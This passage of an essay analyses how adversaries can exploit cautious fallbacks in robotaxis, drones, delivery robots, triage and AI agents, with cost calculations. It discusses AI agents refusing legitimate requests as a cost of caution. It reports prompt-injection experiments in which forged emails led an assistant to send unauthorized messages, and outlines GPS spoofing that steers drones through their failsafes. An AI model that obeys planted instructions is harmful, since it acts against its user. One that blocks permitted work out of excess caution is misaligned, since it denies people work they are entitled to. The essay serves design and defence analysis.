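Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally asks a person to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many requests the cars sent or how many cars stalled. If only one crossing in fifty had prompted a request, 7,000 crossings would have produced 140 requests,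 many within a short time.

This is the street incident that comes closest to real ambiguity. The sensors correctly detected that the signals were dark, but the cars couldn't determine from that what other drivers would do at each intersection. The cars had a rule for the situation but still sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, who could settle the question. That day, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

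Lost cellular service may have been a second cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns of the danger when cars lose contact with remote staff. Adding staff would shorten a backlog but wouldn't help a car that can't reach them. The cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary by Stanford CIS, an internet-law research centre, staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the company treats every car as independent.

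Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The cars can then account for an outage once instead of at every signal. However, an attacker's false report of a power cut could make a car skip a check it would otherwise have made, so Waymo has to protect these reports as carefully as the car's other inputs.

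As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service and told the fleet to pull over. To reproduce the event, an attacker would need to disable signals over a large area, which is much harder than placing a cone, but a natural disaster could also disable them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

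### Moving a drone through its failsafe

In all these cases, the vehicle stopped. *Tractor Beam*, a 2019 study by Juhwan Noh and colleagues, instead used drones' fallback behaviour to make them move, with the aim of removing intruding drones from protected areas. Existing defences often disrupted a drone's navigation, which could leave it hovering over the place the defences were meant to protect.

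Consumer drones use satellite positioning to follow a route, and they switch to a failsafe mode when the signal has an error. Noh and colleagues studied how different models behaved in that mode and after a signal returned. They grouped the drones by this behaviour and designed a way to feed false positions to each group. In field experiments and simulations with four popular models, they could move the drones in a chosen direction with high accuracy.

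The effect depends on the drone trying to correct its position. If a drone is set to stay at one point and a false signal places it 10 metres too far east, it flies west. The attacker therefore needs to know which mode the drone is in and what it will do next, because a false signal that moves a drone in one mode might have no effect in another.

This attack steers the drone, but doubt plays only a small part. An error in the signal triggers the failsafe, and the drone then accepts a false position too readily. A designer could make the drone check the restored signal against its motion sensors or camera before relying on it. That would make the hijacking harder, but an attacker could then keep the drone in failsafe mode by making the sources disagree.

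The delivery robot in the earlier examples took a side street because its decision rule favoured an option that hedged between two models. None of the published experiments reviewed here steered a road vehicle this way. The drone study supports the narrower claim that an adversary who understands a vehicle's fallback behaviour can sometimes use it to control where the vehicle goes.

### When pulling over causes the injury

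A fallback can also do harm without any adversary. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal-risk condition. In SAE International's example of a level 4 failure, the vehicle turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder and parks. An engineering investigation by the consulting firm Exponent later found that the Cruise software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic was a reasonable response to a side impact.

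Suppose pulling over does 1 point of harm after a side impact but 1,000 if someone is under the car, while staying put does 5 points either way because it blocks the lane. If the software is certain of a side impact, it pulls over. A maxmin car that still considered a trapped person possible would stay where it was. More ambiguity would have led to the better choice because the software's mistake was to settle on one account of the crash too soon.

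The accident also shows that designers can't assume pulling over is always a safe fallback, because its safety here depended on where the pedestrian was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, the company recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would remain stationary after certain crashes. Staying put would have been safer for the woman under the car, but the change also adds a situation in which a car may block a traffic lane.

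## Is being easy to freeze an acceptable price for caution?

When Cruise reprogrammed its cars to stay put after certain crashes, it accepted more blocked lanes in return for a lower risk of dragging someone. Any cautious fallback involves a similar trade, which an adversary can make worse by triggering the fallback on purpose. The trade may still be worthwhile, and two proposals for cautious AI agents help explain why.

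### The case for accepting it

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that should avoid disasters its designers couldn't describe in advance. The agent takes its models of the world in order of probability, most probable first, until they cover a share $\beta$ of its total belief, then follows the maxmin rule over that set. It defers to a mentor, who may be a person, whenever every option is worth zero in the worst case, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

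Suppose the agent has never crossed a railway line. One of its models matches the real world exactly until the agent crosses one, and then predicts no reward ever again. Nothing the agent observes before crossing can count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set and stays off the line. If the model starts with a weight of $w$, Cohen and Hutter's theorem implies that

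$$P(\text{agent is the first to cause the event}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

With $w$ at 1 percent, a designer who wants 99 percent assurance needs a $\beta$ of 99.99 percent. Any model to which the agent assigns more than 0.01 percent of its belief is then certain to be in the set. Taking account of false models with very little support makes the agent safe, but also easy to freeze.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their environments can react to everything the agent does, so the result covers an adversary, provided the agent's models include a correct description of it. But the result holds only in the limit, with no bound on how many requests the agent makes first or how many of them an adversary could provoke.

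Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts the chance of harm above a threshold. They tested it in 10,000 episodes of a simulated game with ten actions. The game exploded if a reward was too high, so pursuing reward risked destroying the agent. When the guardrail considered many theories, it rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward, but explosions were frequent when it considered few. At intermediate settings, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

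The guarantee requires considering many theories. The game started with 1,024 equally likely ones. For a 95 percent guarantee that it never drops the true one, the guardrail must keep any theory with at least about 1/20,000 of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems, because a false theory may fit even a very large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. For safety-critical decisions, they still prefer to err on the side of prudence.

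This preference can extend to agents under attack if stopping does little harm, people can undo that harm, wrongful action would be worse, and an attacker gains little from a stop. The last condition appears in neither paper, since both are about avoiding harmful actions and don't address someone who wants the agent to do nothing. All four conditions are plausible for a delivery robot on a quiet footpath.

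### When stopping does harm

Stopping on a tram crossing could destroy the same robot, and stalled robotaxis have blocked traffic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes a general version of this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein argues that this forbids every option, including inaction, because in the relevant cases every option creates some risk to health or the environment. He thinks people overlook this partly because they dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they notice what a change might damage and neglect the benefits they forgo by not changing.

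Sunstein's objection applies to a guardrail that vetoes actions. In Bengio and colleagues' game, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action, and the guardrail did not check whether ending it was safe. If a robot on a tram crossing also checked whether staying put was safe, it might have to reject both staying and driving on.

Sunstein rejects only the strong form of the precautionary principle. In a shorter version of his argument for the Cato Institute, he contrasts the strong form with a weak one that covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. A maxmin agent also avoids paralysis, because it compares worst cases instead of vetoing actions, and at least one action always has the best worst case. If every option has a worst case of zero, Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor. These replies help the robot on the crossing only if its models include the tram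 and the mentor answers in time.

Excessive caution can be dangerous even when the agent keeps moving. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause drew attention to the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in a dense crowd concludes that every way forward is unsafe, then stops or makes needless detours, although a path usually exists. Predicting each person's movements better can work in a sparse crowd, as Trautman (2013) accepts in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. In a dense crowd, the robot can still freeze even if it predicts perfectly where each person would walk if it weren't there. If several people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, but real people would make room for the robot.

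Trautman tested robot planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall. A planner that ignored people's willingness to make room behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one that allowed for it. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The better planner did about as well as a human operator in crowds of nearly one person per square metre.

These results suggest that giving a robot a better model can sometimes reduce both freezing and danger. But adding a model in which people step aside would not help a maxmin robot unless its designers also removed the model in which people don't. After that change, an adversary could block the robot by standing still, or get hurt if the robot relied on the new model for too long.

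Other researchers have changed what the robot does. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* attributes freezing partly to overly cautious predictions, but also calls for a model of how people and robots jointly avoid each other. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where a robot is likely to get stuck and steers it around those places, which reduced freezing by more than 80 percent in difficult tests. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can ask pedestrians to clear a path. These methods are designed for ordinary crowds, and someone who wants to obstruct the robot could ignore its request.

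### Harm that grows with delay

Some delays cause irreversible harm. Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients, and the software passes doubtful cases to a nurse, who spends five minutes on each. Twelve patients arrive every hour, and three of their cases are normally doubtful, so the nurse needs 15 minutes an hour. An attacker who planted contradictions in the patients' records could make all 12 cases doubtful. Reviewing them would take the nurse the whole hour, and someone with internal bleeding might have to wait behind people with sprained ankles.

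The hospital could treat every uncertain case as urgent, but the ranking would then be useless for deciding whom to see first. Extra time spent on one patient delays another, so triage has no fallback that is safe for everyone. A nurse can still spot someone in the queue who looks very ill, which is a reason to keep people involved in such a system.

In network defence, delay helps an attacker who is already inside. If malicious software doubles the number of infected machines every ten minutes, one infected machine will become 64 while a defence system waits an hour for clearer evidence. The system could immediately disconnect every suspicious machine, but the attacker might then make healthy machines look suspicious and trick the system into shutting down the network. Both waiting and disconnecting can cause harm, and the right choice depends on what each machine does.

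### Requests that look identical

Wrongful action is often worse than wrongful inaction, but someone still has to decide how much rightful action to give up to avoid wrongful action. This choice is unusually clear in *prompt injection*, where an attacker plants text in something an AI agent reads to make the agent do what its user didn't want. For example, an email might request a travel refund and claim that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if it is forged.

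Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove what follows if the agent receives exactly the same information in both cases. Any policy must then give payment the same probability, $p$, in both. The agent pays the forged request with probability $p$ and refuses the genuine one with probability $1-p$, so

$$P(\text{pay} \mid \text{forged}) + P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{genuine}) = 1$$

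If an agent can't tell a forged payment request from a genuine one, it can be sure of never paying the forged one only by always refusing the genuine one too. If it decides by tossing a fair coin, it will pay the forged request half the time and refuse the genuine one half the time.

The theorem doesn't rank the two errors, but a designer can. Suppose paying a forged request costs $1,000 and refusing a genuine one costs $10. If a share $s$ of identical-looking requests are forged, always refusing is cheaper when

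$$1000\,s > 10\,(1-s)$$

which means when more than about 1 percent are forged. Someone who wanted to stop genuine refunds could therefore send just over one forgery for every 99 genuine requests. A designer who responded sensibly would block them all, and the attacker would have frozen the refund system without receiving any money.

The proof is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because it applies only where two such cases exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that every system will face them. If the agent can ask the department head through a channel the attacker doesn't control, the cases no longer look the same. But the researchers argue that indistinguishable cases will become more common as agents gain autonomy, since no set of checks can cover every claim an attacker might invent.

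Their experiments show how persuasive false claims can be. A language model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorized it to send anything, and revised them based on the results. The assistant sent an unauthorized email in 96.7 percent of scenarios with the revised emails, compared with 0.67 percent with the original ones. A more careful agent might have noticed the forgeries, so the results don't show that they were indistinguishable. But designers have a strong reason to impose a blanket refusal on an agent that falls for them this often.

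### What an attacker gains from a stop

An attacker may profit directly from an AI agent's inaction, as a polluter does while a regulator waits. The attacker may also want people to turn off the agent's caution, since enough fake warning signs can lead designers to make their robots ignore real ones.

The gain can be much larger when many copies run the same software. Suppose a false report in a shared hazard database stops all 500 of a company's delivery robots at once. If one operator can answer 30 requests an hour, the last robot waits almost 17 hours. People can easily walk around one stopped robot, but hundreds could block footpaths across a city, including those that ambulance crews need. The harm per robot therefore rises with the number that stop.

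Designers could reduce this risk by giving the robots different software or different sources of information, so that an attacker would need several false reports. But the designers would then have more systems to test, and some robots might miss a real hazard that the others recognized. Different software may also help less than expected, because planted documents that make one language model refuse often make others refuse too.

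### The break-even number

Caution is worthwhile over a given period if

$$H > n\,c$$

where $H$ is the harm it prevents, $n$ is the number of freezes and $c$ is their average cost. The break-even number of freezes is $H/c$. Without an adversary, designers can estimate $n$ from experience. With one, they can't, because the adversary influences both how many freezes occur and where.

Suppose caution prevents four accidents a year in the robot fleet, each costing $20,000, so $H$ is $80,000. A freeze on an ordinary footpath costs $10 in operator time and late parcels, while one on a tram crossing costs $40,000 on average. The table shows how the break-even number depends on where the robots freeze.

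| Where the robots freeze | Average cost of a freeze | Break-even freezes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only on ordinary footpaths | $10 | 8,000 |
| One freeze in 1,000 on a tram crossing | $50 | 1,600 |
| Only on tram crossings | $40,000 | 2 |

If the robots freeze 3,000 times a year without an attack, all on ordinary footpaths, caution costs $30,000 and leaves a net benefit of $50,000. An adversary could cancel that benefit by causing 5,000 more footpath freezes, or just two on tram crossings. Designers must therefore limit the cost of the worst single freeze before the average cost, for example by programming the robots never to stop on the rails.

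Limiting the harm from each freeze doesn't by itself limit the total harm, since an adversary may repeat the attack. The total also depends on how much work each freeze takes. If a fake sign takes ten minutes to put up and stops one robot, 5,000 freezes require more than 800 hours. If one database report stops all 500 robots, ten reports cause the same number of freezes. The robots would also face a long wait for an operator.

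The formula can also undervalue caution. An adversary who can freeze a cautious robot might be able to lure an incautious one into a trap, so caution may prevent more harm during an attack than in an ordinary year. Designers can also choose how cautious to make a robot. If a stricter rule would prevent one more $20,000 accident a year but cause 2,500 more freezes at $10 each, they should keep the current rule, because the extra freezes would cost $25,000.

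### Requiring sensors to agree

A designer can make false stops rarer by requiring at least two of three sensors to report a hazard before the system shuts down. Industrial safety systems often use this arrangement. Suppose each of a robot's three sensors falsely reports a hazard 1 percent of the time and misses a real one 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The last two columns show what happens if an attacker makes one sensor report a hazard constantly, or prevents it from ever reporting one.

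| Reports needed to stop | False stops | Missed hazards | False stops, one sensor stuck on | Missed hazards, one sensor stuck off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | 2% | 10% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% | 0.01% | 100% |

Requiring two reports instead of one cuts false stops by a factor of about 100 but makes missed hazards 58 times as common. Suppose one decision in 1,000 involves a real hazard. Over a million decisions, the two-report rule avoids about 29,400 false stops and misses about seven more hazards. If a false stop costs $10 and an accident costs $20,000, the rule saves $294,000 on stops and adds about $143,000 in accidents. If an accident cost more than about $41,000, the rule would lose money overall.

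The calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. Fog can blind a camera and a lidar together, and an attacker may be able to fool two sensors with one object. Voting also makes it easier to hide a real hazard. If an attacker disables one sensor, the robot misses 10 percent of hazards under the two-of-three rule, compared with 0.25 percent if any report can stop it. A designer who fears a collision more than a freeze may therefore prefer to keep the more sensitive rule and make each stop less disruptive.

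### Partial and timed fallbacks

A robot can lose less by slowing down than by stopping. Suppose the robot on the footpath with no side street could crawl past the roadworks sign, gaining 8 points if the path is clear and losing only 1 if there is a trench, because it would stop at the edge. Crawling is worth about 7.6 points under the map model and 0.8 under the sign model, while full speed is worth 10 under the map model. A maxmin robot would crawl past a fake sign, and would lose about 2.4 points to the attacker instead of 10.

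This depends on the robot detecting the edge. If it fell into more than about 4 percent of the trenches it approached, losing 28 points each time, the worst case for crawling would be below zero and the robot would stop. If the designers underestimated how often it falls, it would crawl into some trenches that a fully cautious robot would avoid.

A time limit caps how long a freeze can last, and could have ended Autoware's half-hour wait beside two cardboard boxes. But if the robot drives on when the time runs out, it will drive into any trench that is still there, and an attacker who knows the limit can wait for it to expire. Returning to the depot by the path it has just used is usually safer, but the attacker has still stopped the delivery. In triage, a limit could move a doubtful patient to the front of the nurse's queue after five minutes, which would make the other patients in it wait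 longer.

### Looking for more evidence

The agent can also use the pause to find out which model is right. Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, proposes that a system should act on an explanation only when its support exceeds a threshold that rises with the stakes. Below the threshold, the system tells people what the competing explanations are, how plausible each is and what evidence would decide between them. The robot might ask an operator for a second camera view of the ground behind the sign, so that the operator doesn't have to guess.

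Pareschi uses an epidemic and a cyberattack as worked examples, and notes that an attacker may shape the evidence to encourage a premature conclusion. An attacker could also do the opposite and keep two explanations so evenly supported that neither reaches the threshold for a decision. Because that threshold is highest when the stakes are high, delaying a decision may be easiest when delay does the most harm.

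Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments provide some evidence that context can help agents refuse more unauthorized requests without refusing more legitimate ones. They gave agents limited authority and then sent a request that exceeded it. Without any history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 percent of these requests. After it had seen earlier legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7 percent, while agents still carried out at least 93 percent of permitted requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell less, from 36.2 to 24.5 percent. The researchers warn that an attacker who can shape the early history may teach the agent the wrong limits.

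Letting the robot use more evidence to settle its doubts also carries a safety risk. If it goes on whenever a photograph shows a clear path, and photographs are 95 percent accurate, it will drive into one in 20 of the real trenches it would otherwise have stopped for. Requiring a second, independent photograph would reduce that to one in 400, but the robot would have to wait longer, and the attacker's lamp might spoil both pictures. Designers therefore need to choose where the robot waits before they decide how many photographs it should take.
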